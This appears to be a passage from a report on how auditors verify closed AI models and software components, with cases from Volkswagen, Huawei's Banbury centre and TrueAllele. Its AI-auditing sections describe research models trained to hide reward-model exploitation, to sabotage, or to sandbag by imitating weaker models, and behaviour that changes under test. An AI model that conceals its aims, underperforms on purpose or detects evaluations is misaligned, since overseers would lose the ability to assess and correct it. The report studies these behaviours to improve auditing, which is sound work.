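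California has started by regulating auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that auditors who check compliance with state law must register from January 2029, although a governor's order has brought some deadlines forward by about a year. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, and must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Developers have some incentive to volunteer for an audit, because it can reduce their legal liability for harm.

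### When an EU demand meets a US export ban

A company can be legally required to give access and legally barred from giving it at the same time. Suppose a Californian developer sells a model in the EU, and the Commission uses Article 92 to request access to a version without safeguards. The US Commerce Department has already sent the developer a letter that lets foreign customers use the public version but requires a licence before any foreign person uses the version without safeguards. The letter is narrower than the June 2026 order, which took the models off the European market altogether.

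If the developer has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion, the Commission could fine it up to $1.2 billion for refusing. Wilfully breaking US export law can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The AI Act has no exception for a foreign export ban, and the US rules have none for a foreign regulator's demand. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws it lists, which include US sanctions on Cuba and Iran but not the EAR.

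The developer can apply for a licence and ask the Commission to extend its deadline. The US government may take up to 90 days to decide, so the developer should apply as soon as the Commission begins informal talks. If the US government refuses, the Commission could still appoint US citizens to test the model in the United States, since Article 92 allows independent experts. These testers would report scores and conclusions but no controlled technology, much as the drone's audit team divides its work. This is probably the best fallback, though the developer should first confirm with BIS that the letter allows a US citizen to test on behalf of a foreign authority. Sending EU officials to a supervised inspection room in California would not help, because they would be foreign persons there too.

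The developer could instead offer substitute evidence, such as its internal test results or a report from CAISI. The Commission might accept this evidence if its question were narrow, but internal results would not be enough if it doubted the developer's honesty. As a last resort, the developer could withdraw the model from the EU. That would end European customers' exposure to any risk from the model, but the Commission might still want to know whether it had been safe while on sale.

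No EU court has decided whether a US ban excuses a refusal under Article 92, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate. Lawyers also dispute whether remote use of a model is an export, and if it is not, the letter might not be valid. The US testing framework might have offered a route to access, but it is unclear whether any foreign government can qualify as a "trusted partner" with early access, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the June executive order does not address export controls, and that a model designated for its advanced cyber capabilities is a strong candidate for them. The Commission is likely to want access to the same models.

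## Testing a closed component from outside

An auditor who can run the drone's route planner but not read its source code can still disprove a claim about it. If the maker claims that the planner never draws a path within 5 metres of a live line, one path at 3 metres disproves it. Outputs can also support a claim about outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access each had to the models it audited. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, access to the internals cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditing networks.

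In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained 8 models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then planted one flaw, such as a reversed risk factor, in each of 24 copies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times through a tool that returned only predictions. The researchers did not tell it about the planted flaws, and it found them in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems. Of those the researchers could check, 60% failed a test fixed in advance, although most of the failures were real but small irregularities. The conditions favoured the auditor, because each model had only 25 inputs and returned the same predictions to every user.

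### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the planner has an unknown chance *p* of heading for a no-fly zone on any one flight, and the auditor runs *n* independent flights. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants the largest *p* that a clean series leaves plausible. By convention this is the value at which a clean series would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

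Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The result is a 95% upper limit, which means that a planner worse than the limit would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the planner is good enough.

To support a rate of 1 in 100, the auditor therefore needs about 300 clean flights, and to support the drone's whole claim of 1 in 10,000, about 30,000. The two simulators in the maker's access agreement complete 48 flights a day, so the whole claim would take 625 working days. If failures occur, the auditor needs more trials to support the same rate:

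| Failures seen in *n* trials | 95% upper limit | Trials to support 1 in 100 | Trials to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 475 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 63,000 |

The auditor has to choose the test plan, such as 300 flights with no errors, before the trials start. A planner that errs on 1 flight in 100 has about a 5% chance of completing 300 flights without an error, so a maker who secretly ran the test 14 times would have about an even chance of at least one error-free series. If the maker repairs the planner after a failure, the count starts again, because the repaired planner is a different product.

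The 300-flight test in the top row, which allows no failures, often rejects good products. A planner that errs on 1 flight in 500, five times better than its contract requires, passes only 55% of the time. If the auditor runs 630 flights and allows two failures, the same planner passes 87% of the time, while one that errs on 1 flight in 100 passes only 5% of the time. The agreed 15 days allow 720 flights, which is enough for the longer test.

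If the division of the claim holds, the auditor can replace the 30,000 flights with about 300 for the planner and 300 for the monitor. Every monitor trial must be a flight that heads for a zone. The planner might take 30,000 flights to produce that many, so the auditor feeds bad routes straight to the monitor. These invented routes may be easier to stop than the planner's own mistakes. If the planner mostly errs in gusts, and gusts also make the drone brake late, the monitor will fail more often in real flights than the trials suggest. The auditor can reduce this problem by replaying every bad route from the planner's tests in the same weather.

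Each of the two 95% limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum, 10%. The auditor can therefore state the combined figure with at least 90% confidence. Raising the confidence to 95% requires about 370 clean trials for each part instead of 300.

Dividing the claim does not reduce the testing that the navigation unit needs, because both parts rely on it. A fault that gives both parts wrong data on 1 flight in 5,000 is enough to make the drone's claim false, and 300 trials of the unit would have only a 6% chance of exposing it.

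This arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose one real job in five passes near a no-fly zone and the planner errs on a tenth of those, or 2% of all jobs. If only 3 of the auditor's 300 flights go near a zone, the auditor has a 73% chance of seeing no errors, but if 60 do, the auditor will almost certainly see at least one. The auditor can draw the test flights at random from the power company's past jobs, or deliberately fly more of the dangerous ones and weight the results by how common such jobs are in real use.

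### Failure rates too low to test

No realistic number of tests can establish the reliability that the most critical systems need. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A tester running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years. Some statistical models predict reliability from the rate at which engineers find and fix bugs. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from six programs and found that reaching the target would still take tens of thousands of years of testing or more.

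Butler and Finelli also examined a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system acts on a majority vote. Estimating the failure rate of such a system by multiplying the versions' failure rates, as the drone's auditor does with the planner and the monitor, assumes that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli found that experiments could not justify that assumption at such low failure rates. The drone's claim is far less demanding. At 20 minutes a flight, 1 intrusion in 10,000 flights is about 3 in 10,000 hours, which they would class as moderate reliability.

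Some claims by AI developers run into the same limit. RobotCorp claims that its coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Supporting that claim by testing would take 30,000 harmless three-month deployments, or 7,500 years of operation. The company could run 30,000 copies at once, but the test would finish only when the three months were over, and any failure might be the harm that the claim was meant to exclude.

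### Products that behave differently under test

Sample size calculations also assume that a product behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. This assumption was false for about 11 million Volkswagen diesel cars. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed, published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the running time and the air pressure, and then switched the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed, which repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed.

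The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation that expected American diesels to be clean, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars. The engineers put portable analysers in the cars and drove them in ordinary traffic. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. The engineers published the results in 2014.

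The road measurements showed that the cars' emissions were too high but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the cars again and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had made clear that they would not certify its 2016 models without an explanation.

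Outsiders who wanted to read the engine software were hindered by Section 1201 of US copyright law, which generally forbids breaking a digital lock on copyrighted software, even just to study it. Before the scandal, campaigners had asked the US Copyright Office to exempt research on car software. Carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency opposed the request. The agency feared that owners would alter their engines and pollute more. The Librarian of Congress granted an exemption in October 2015 but delayed it for a year. Computer scientists later found the test-detection code in copies of the software.

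The drone's auditor can borrow from the road test by buying drones from a dealer instead of accepting samples from the maker, and by flying ordinary inspections. In the simulator, the auditor can replay sensor data recorded on real flights, because the component might detect a test from artificially smooth wind or position data. The auditor should also keep the scenarios secret. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust a model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

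### Anthropic's auditing game

A carmaker has to write the code that detects a test, but an AI model may learn to hide something without anyone intending it. In 2025 Anthropic ran a game to see whether auditors could find what a model was hiding. Its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The training data included invented documents describing 52 such flaws, such as supposedly giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or quote a country's population. The model learned to exploit these flaws, and further training taught it to conceal that objective.

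Four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective. Three could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The comparison covers only four teams, and because the fourth lacked both the weights and the data, the result does not show which of the two made the difference.

Later work suggests that both mattered. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested AI agents on the same puzzle. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents solved it in 42%. The most useful tools were a search engine for the training data and interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something a person can read. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the hidden objective in an openly available model,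 simple black-box methods failed to reveal it. One pattern of internal activity appeared when the model exploited the flaws, but the researchers could not tell whether an auditor would have understood it.

Other experiments had results more favourable to outside testing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and sent an AI investigator to find them. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. The best tool was a black-box one that had the model continue many fragments of raw text. It raised the success rate to 58.0%, higher than any tool that examined the model's internals. However, public chat services rarely let customers feed a model raw text, so an outside auditor would have to negotiate for this access.

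The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor does not know which type a real product resembles.

Testing from outside works best on models that don't conceal their behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic without teaching them to hide it. In a blind test, a human auditor read transcripts of automated test conversations and, within two hours, identified all three and cleared two harmless models. The automated auditor's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three. The experiment did not cover models that conceal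 their aims or detect that they are being tested.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run by the UK AI Security Institute and others, in which a different team of auditors tried to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests of ability, a behaviour called sandbagging. The team could not reliably tell these models from harmless ones. Black-box methods failed when the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, whose wrong answers look like honest ignorance. Retraining the models on one correct example restored their full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. Retraining also requires the ability to alter the model, which an outside tester does not have.

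### Checking which model a service runs

Suppose an auditor has tested a model and a company now offers it online. Customers never receive the model file, so they cannot compute its hash to check that the model is the same one. But they can compare its answers with the original's.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The tester sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. The tester compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and counts the matches. For example, two answers from the trusted copy might match in 12 places on average, two from the service also in 12, and one from each in only 9. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the models were the same, the three averages would be about equal and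 the statistic would be near zero. To see whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the statistic. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

In simulations, the test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included further training, hidden watermarks in the text, and rounding the weights to fewer digits to save money. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest rounding. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per test. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. The answers from some services were further from the original's than another model's would have been.

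Researchers have since used the test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combines it with a fingerprinting tool that identifies a model from its replies. Both methods indicated that one service was not faithfully providing the GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 models it advertised. The paper warns that a pass does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sampled.

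The test also needs a trusted reference. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but for a closed model the tester has to rely on the developer's official service or on answers saved during the audit. A mismatch with saved answers shows that the model has changed since the audit, but not whether it has become less safe. A dishonest provider could also use the genuine model only for prompts that look like tests, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars fully controlled their emissions only during laboratory tests. Customers can make this harder by testing with everyday questions. Attestation by protected hardware can identify the software directly, if the provider agrees to use it.

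Statistics help little if the provider falsifies the answers more subtly. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answered some of the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the predictions did no better than chance at spotting the false answers, however many queries they made. Auditors who also saw the model's internal activity did better, because it carried traces of the input the model had actually processed.

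### Where outside testing is enough

There is a serious case for outside testing, though Google went too far in 2021 when it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than reading its source code. The Volkswagen fraud came to light because engineers measured exhaust, without seeing any code. Many people outside a company also use its products in ways its staff do not anticipate. As *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes, researchers and users often see behaviour that may never emerge in controlled tests. An auditor who needs no secrets from the maker is also easier to replace, and so has less reason to please it.

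Goyal and colleagues add that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access with more data. They trained detectors to spot lies in language models' replies and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on 3,000 replies without access to the model's internals scored 0.90 on average. One trained on only 100 replies but with access to a single internal layer scored 0.92, so extra data made up for most of the missing access. Even detectors with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from their training data.

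These are good reasons to doubt that white-box access guarantees a sound audit, but outputs alone cannot support every claim. Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box evaluation to doing biology without a microscope. The comparison fits claims about capabilities a model may not show in testing, but not a claim about position error, which a surveyor can measure on the ground. Outside testing can support the 3-metre limit of the drone's navigation unit under the conditions tested, and the planner's rate of 1 in 100 if the auditor flies realistic jobs with units bought from a dealer. It cannot show how either component will behave in conditions that nobody thought to test.

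Claims about resisting attack are the hardest to support this way. The rule of three assumes that real inputs are distributed much like the test inputs, but an attacker searches for the one input that works and can then share it with thousands of others. A model that refuses 30,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests may still answer the next one if it is cleverly worded. Testers spent thousands of hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, and three days after its release the US government restricted the model over a narrower method. An auditor can report which attacks the testers tried and how long they spent, but cannot estimate a failure rate from the absence of successful attacks.

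## Inspecting a closed component under supervision

An auditor who cannot take a closed component away may still be able to read it under conditions the owner sets. Reading the navigation unit's firmware, for example, could show how the unit responds to kinds of satellite signal loss that nobody thought to test from outside. Some conditions, however, rule out a thorough inspection.

### Four arrangements

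Owners use four main arrangements. The table starts with the one that intrudes least on the owner.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote session | The auditor reads files on the owner's server through a locked, monitored laptop | The files, which stay on the owner's computers | Little money, but the owner sees everything the auditor opens and cannot stop a photograph of the screen |
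| Reading room | The auditor reads on the owner's premises, on a computer with no network connection and without a phone | The files, against photographs and copying as well | Travel, and work without the auditor's usual tools and colleagues |
| Clean team | A few named people see the component and pass only agreed conclusions to the rest of the audit team | Secrets that people could carry in their heads to a rival or a foreign colleague | Extra staff, limits on their later work, and facts that may not reach the person who needs them |
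| Cleared staff in a dedicated facility | Specialists vetted by the government examine the component full time in a secure building that the owner pays for | The owner's secrets and the state's | A building, dozens of salaries and months of vetting for each recruit |

Tlaie and Farrell point out that, for AI models, remote sessions add ways for a component to be stolen. An attacker may trick an evaluator into giving up a password, or an evaluator may leave login details somewhere unsecured. On-site visits reduce these risks but are difficult across borders, because governments may see foreign inspectors as intruders and fear espionage. Tlaie and Farrell suggest voluntary visits until an international body can arrange them.

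Reading rooms are routine in American patent cases, where one side inspects the other's code. The federal court for Northern California has a model order that puts the code on a computer with no network connection, in a form the reader can search. The owner may watch the reader, but only to prevent copying. Searching saves a lot of time. If the navigation unit's firmware has 20,000 lines and two engineers each read 50 lines an hour, they need 25 working days to read everything. If they can search for the 2,000 lines that calculate the position, they can read those in two and a half days.

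Companies planning a merger use clean teams to keep their sales staff from seeing each other's prices before the deal closes. In the drone's audit, the US citizen who reads the navigation unit's documents acts as a one-person clean team. Suppose the source code shows that the unit repeats its last position for two seconds after it loses its signal. The reader may see nothing wrong. Their colleagues know that the drone can travel 24 metres in that time, eight times the error the unit's contract allows, but haven't seen the code. The team can avoid missing such a problem by agreeing on questions beforehand, such as how far the reported position can be wrong and for how long.

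### The Huawei centre

The fullest public record of cleared staff at work comes from the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. British telecoms operators had bought a lot of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, and the government wanted to manage the risk to national security. The centre opened in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the government. Huawei owned and funded it, while the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, led for the government and approved the programme of work. From 2014, an oversight board reported on the centre to the National Security Adviser every year. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

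The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). All of them needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold, and recruits worked under escort until they got it, typically for six months. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) records that three people failed the vetting after starting work. Many other candidates had dropped out earlier because of the requirement, shrinking an already small pool of specialists.

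The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) moved in 2018 into a building that both sides had to trust. British security teams assessed the building, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code. The centre's budget that year was 160% of the previous year's, partly because of the move, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report.

Since Huawei paid the inspectors, the board hired Ernst & Young to check each year that they could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, while the NCSC assessed their technical skill separately. Ernst & Young found small problems of a kind an owner can cause without refusing access. In 2019 Huawei was late with 5 of 30 requests for hardware and 3 of 27 for software, and one late delivery delayed a review, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). The centre's director also managed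 its finances and staffing under letters of authority from Huawei, and in December 2020 one expired before Huawei issued the next. The board concluded each year that the centre's independence was intact.

In 2018 the inspectors completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators. They also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library, in four different versions. Huawei had cut this to six in the newer software, but the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the code still appeared vulnerable to 10 publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. An outside tester might have triggered one of those flaws but would have struggled to count the copies. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe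 Chinese state interference had caused them.

### Matching the source code to the shipped software

The inspectors read source code, but the operators ran programs that Huawei had built from that code in China. The inspection was evidence about British networks only if the programs matched the code. To check, the centre tried to build each product from its own copy of the source code and compare the result with the program Huawei shipped. The board called such a match binary equivalence. The files did not have to be identical, but someone had to be able to explain every difference.

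The first attempt to reproduce the programs, in 2011, failed because Huawei's delivery team had been sending the centre only the code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it by the end of 2017. The centre still could not reproduce the programs, because Huawei's own build process did not give the same result twice. Engineers found build machines containing files left over from earlier builds, and compilers whose output could vary for the same source code. Some components with the same version number differed significantly. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings at the time.

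By mid-2018 the engineers could repeatedly build one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could use that version because it depended on other software their networks did not have. By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds. Huawei then committed to matching all officially released versions of the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board was not reassured, because the matching was still a special project for Britain rather than a normal result of Huawei's build process. Attestable builds, which run the compiler inside protected hardware, are a newer way to address the same problem.

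In 2019 Britain's four operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, so the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five belonged to a global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this and could not rely on reviews in other countries.

### The downgrade to limited assurance

In its 2017 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". A year later, the board said it could give "only limited assurance". One reason was that nobody could confirm that the programs the operators ran were built from the code the inspectors had read. The other was that many products relied on another supplier's old operating system, which would lose normal support in 2020, often before Huawei planned to retire the product.

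The board did not blame the inspectors, whose skills it called world-class. The NCSC argued that finding these problems showed the arrangement was working. That is fair, since testing the equipment from outside would not have exposed the build process. But the matching problem had existed since at least 2011, and for several years afterwards the government was reassured by reviews of code that might not have been the code in its networks.

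In 2019 the NCSC went further and advised that even limited assurance was possible only because the centre understood the defects well enough for the NCSC to direct repairs in an emergency. The 2020 report left the level of assurance unchanged. In 2021 the board reported progress on particular faults but no overall improvement in quality. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reports that the government stopped publishing the reports that year, so the public does not know what the inspectors have found since.

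### How the 2020 US export rules changed the judgement

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive items subject to the EAR. Huawei replaced many American components with its own designs, and the NCSC expected to be able to assess the modified products. In January 2020 the NCSC advised operators that they could keep using Huawei equipment within limits.

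On 15 May 2020 the US government widened the restrictions. Any company in the world now needed a licence to supply Huawei with chips that Huawei had designed, if it made them with equipment derived from controlled US technology. The proportion of American content no longer mattered. The NCSC published its analysis in July and identified two consequences for inspection.

The first was that Huawei could no longer send affected designs and finished programs to Banbury, because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also on the list. The NCSC considered its whole strategy for Huawei unworkable while this lasted. On 1 November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a new company that was not on the list. The HCSEC Oversight Board described this as the only way to keep the centre running.

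A new company could not solve the problem with the chips. Huawei could use general-purpose processors from other suppliers, but it would have to redesign its products around them, and the NCSC did not trust Huawei's engineers to do this safely. Alternatively, Huawei or a partner could design and make chips without American tools. The inspectors would then have to examine new and untested tools as well as the chips, and probably could not hire enough people. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be "extremely challenging" and perhaps impossible.

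The NCSC therefore stopped covering new 5G equipment that Huawei had redesigned because of the US rule, which under NCSC policy meant that operators could not use it. It continued to cover older equipment and, for a short transition subject to consultation, fibre broadband equipment, because only one other fibre supplier was ready and depending on a single company seemed the greater risk. The government announced its decision the same day in DCMS's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020).

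Besides its concerns about inspection, the NCSC feared that Huawei would run short of parts, and expected the US government to tighten the rules again if Huawei found a way round them. The American rule changed the British judgement without revealing any new flaw in the equipment. The drone's auditor could face the same difficulty on a smaller scale if an export rule makes the supplier replace the navigation unit's processor, because the earlier inspection would provide little evidence about the new unit.

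### TrueAllele and the terms of a viewing

A criminal defendant has far fewer resources than the Huawei centre, which had staff, time and government backing. TrueAllele, a program from the American company Cybergenetics, interprets DNA samples too small or too mixed for ordinary analysis. It calculates how much more probable the data are if a particular person contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did. Prosecutors use the result as evidence, and defendants have asked to see the source code, which Cybergenetics treats as a trade secret.

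Courts have disagreed about whether scientists need a DNA-analysis program's source code to validate it. A Pennsylvania appeals court held in 2012 that they do not, and New York's highest court upheld a conviction based on TrueAllele, one such program, in 2022. The main decision the other way is *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), from the state's Appellate Division. Prosecutors had charged Pickett with a murder in Jersey City, and TrueAllele linked him to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. A judge held a pretrial hearing on whether the science was generally accepted, and Pickett's lawyers asked for the code.

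Cybergenetics offered a viewing under a confidentiality agreement, and the defence proposed a court order instead:

| Condition | Cybergenetics' first offer | Defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A stand-alone computer that accepts no storage devices | A stand-alone computer from Cybergenetics, with any software the expert needs |
| Notes | By hand, and surrendered to the company | Notes, excerpts of code and screenshots for the expert's report |
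| Supervision | A company representative and constant video recording | None specified |
| Excluded experts | Anyone with a commercial, research or employment interest in competing software | Anyone who develops competing software or has a commercial or employment interest in it |
| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1 million fine and liability for all other consequences | Civil and criminal sanctions |

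The company later let the expert keep the notes, but it still required pen and paper and acceptance of the liability. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer and the defence's expert, objected that he could not compile or run the code, and that a ban on email would stop him consulting biologists and statisticians. He doubted that any expert would accept the liability.

Mark Perlin, Cybergenetics' co-founder and the prosecution's expert, estimated that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines of dense mathematical code at ten lines an hour would take 17,000 hours, or eight and a half years of full-time work. He was arguing that the defence did not need the code, but his estimate also suggests that the viewing he offered would be inadequate. An expert reading at that speed for ten eight-hour days would cover 800 lines, less than 0.5% of the program. An expert who can run the code does not have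 to read all of it, because they can run it on chosen samples and check whether each stage does what the published method requires.

The trial judge refused the request, and in February 2021 the Appellate Division reversed him. It held that when prosecutors rely on new software of this kind, a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the source code under a protective order, and to the records of its design, testing, bugs and changes. To decide whether the need is real, a judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. The prosecutor had conceded that no independent party had ever examined the code.

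The court relied on earlier cases in which code review had exposed errors, including errors in a breathalyser and two other DNA programs. One of those programs was STRmix, whose makers replied in STRmix (2021) that some of what the court had been told about it was incorrect. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source* (2021) reports that the prosecutor's office asked the court to reconsider on similar grounds. The argument for access is strong even without STRmix, because although Cybergenetics had over thirty validation studies and publications, its own current or former staff took part in the studies, and the campaign group Upturn told the court that the version used against Pickett was newer than any version tested in them.

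### When the auditor's material is the secret

Unlike the inspectors in these cases, AI evaluators often have secrets of their own. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs information that the other wants to withhold. A developer protects its model, while an evaluator protects its test questions, since a developer who has seen them could train the model to pass. If the evaluator sends the questions through the developer's service, the developer can record them. Partly for this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a semi-private set of puzzles and withheld their fully private set.

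The problem is worst for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about their design is secret as soon as anyone produces it. A tester who knows how a weapon works cannot show a developer the right answer to a test question, and even the question can reveal which detail matters. Most of the developer's staff lack the clearance to read the questions, the model's answers or the score sheet.

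In 2024 Anthropic began working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Outside specialists usually go to the model, but Anthropic put a version of Claude into a top-secret government computing environment, where the NNSA's specialists could question it. The specialists did not have to reveal their questions to Anthropic, but Anthropic had to trust the government with its model.

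To help Anthropic learn from the tests, the NNSA gave it a list of warning signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an innocent one about, say, power stations or cancer treatment. The list was sensitive but not classified, so ordinary engineers could use it. Anthropic and the NNSA used it to develop a classifier. In a trial with a few hundred invented conversations, the classifier flagged about 95% of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones. Real users who are trying to hide their purpose may be harder to catch.

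This kind of test is hard for a relying party to evaluate. Anthropic published the classifier's score but not the results of the classified sessions, so a foreign regulator has to rely on what the developer and the US government say. The testers could state, without revealing any physics, how many specialists took part and for how many hours, which version they tested, whether its safeguards were on, and whether they found anything that required a change.

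### Does inspection leak weaknesses?

Owners often object that an inspector who finds a flaw can exploit it or pass it on. The Huawei centre's record supports part of this objection, because about 40 people with the source code found hundreds of problems in a year. The NCSC warned that an attacker who knew of them and could reach the equipment might shut down parts of a network.

In June 2017 Reuters reported that Western technology companies, including Cisco, IBM and SAP, had let Russian authorities review the source code of security products as a condition of selling them in Russia. The official purpose was to find backdoors that foreign spies could use. Symantec, a security software company, had stopped taking part because it doubted that a testing laboratory was independent enough of the Russian state. That October, Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had allowed a review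 of ArcSight, which the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its networks. Echelon, a Russian company with military ties, did the review for a Russian defence agency.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise replied that the review had taken place at its own research centre outside Russia, under close supervision, and that no code had left the premises. Echelon's president told Reuters that he had to report any vulnerabilities to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission.

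Section 1655 of the US defence authorisation act for 2019, which Congress passed in August 2018, requires companies that sell technology to the Pentagon to disclose whether they have let certain foreign governments review the source code of products it uses. The requirement covers reviews going back five years. The law does not ban such reviews, but the Pentagon can require steps to reduce the risk. The Pentagon did not propose detailed rules for contractors until November 2024.

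The safeguards in the ArcSight review were well suited to preventing code theft, but did much less to stop knowledge of a flaw from leaking, because an engineer can remember a flaw and describe it in a sentence. It is more important to control whom the inspectors work for and where their findings go first. From 2012 the Huawei centre sent each finding to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, so that Huawei could not hide a flaw from its customers. In rare cases the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details until the operators had protected themselves, as it did in 2019. Ernst & Young found that three reports on low-impact issues had gone to Huawei early, and the centre changed its software to prevent this.

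A component's flaws remain when its owner refuses inspection, and attackers can look for them by taking apart the shipped program without its source code. Many of the problems in Huawei's equipment were basic, such as default passwords. An owner is right to refuse an inspector who must report to a hostile government. That reason for refusing is much weaker when an independent auditor reports flaws first to the owner and then to the people who have to protect themselves.

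### Judging whether an inspection was real

A company may say that independent experts have inspected its code when they spent an afternoon watching an engineer scroll through it. A relying party can ask the auditor these questions:

- **Did the inspected code match the product?** The drone's auditor should build the firmware in the reading room and copy down its digest, which for SHA-256 is 64 characters. The auditor can then compare it with the digest of the firmware in a unit bought from a dealer.
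- **Who chose what to inspect?** In 2021 the Huawei board warned that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products. An owner who picks the files can leave out the worst ones.
- **Could the inspectors run the code and use their own tools?** If not, they could read how a calculation should work but could not check what it produced.
- **How much did they cover?** The auditor should state the hours, the number of inspectors and the share of the code they read, and explain how they chose it.
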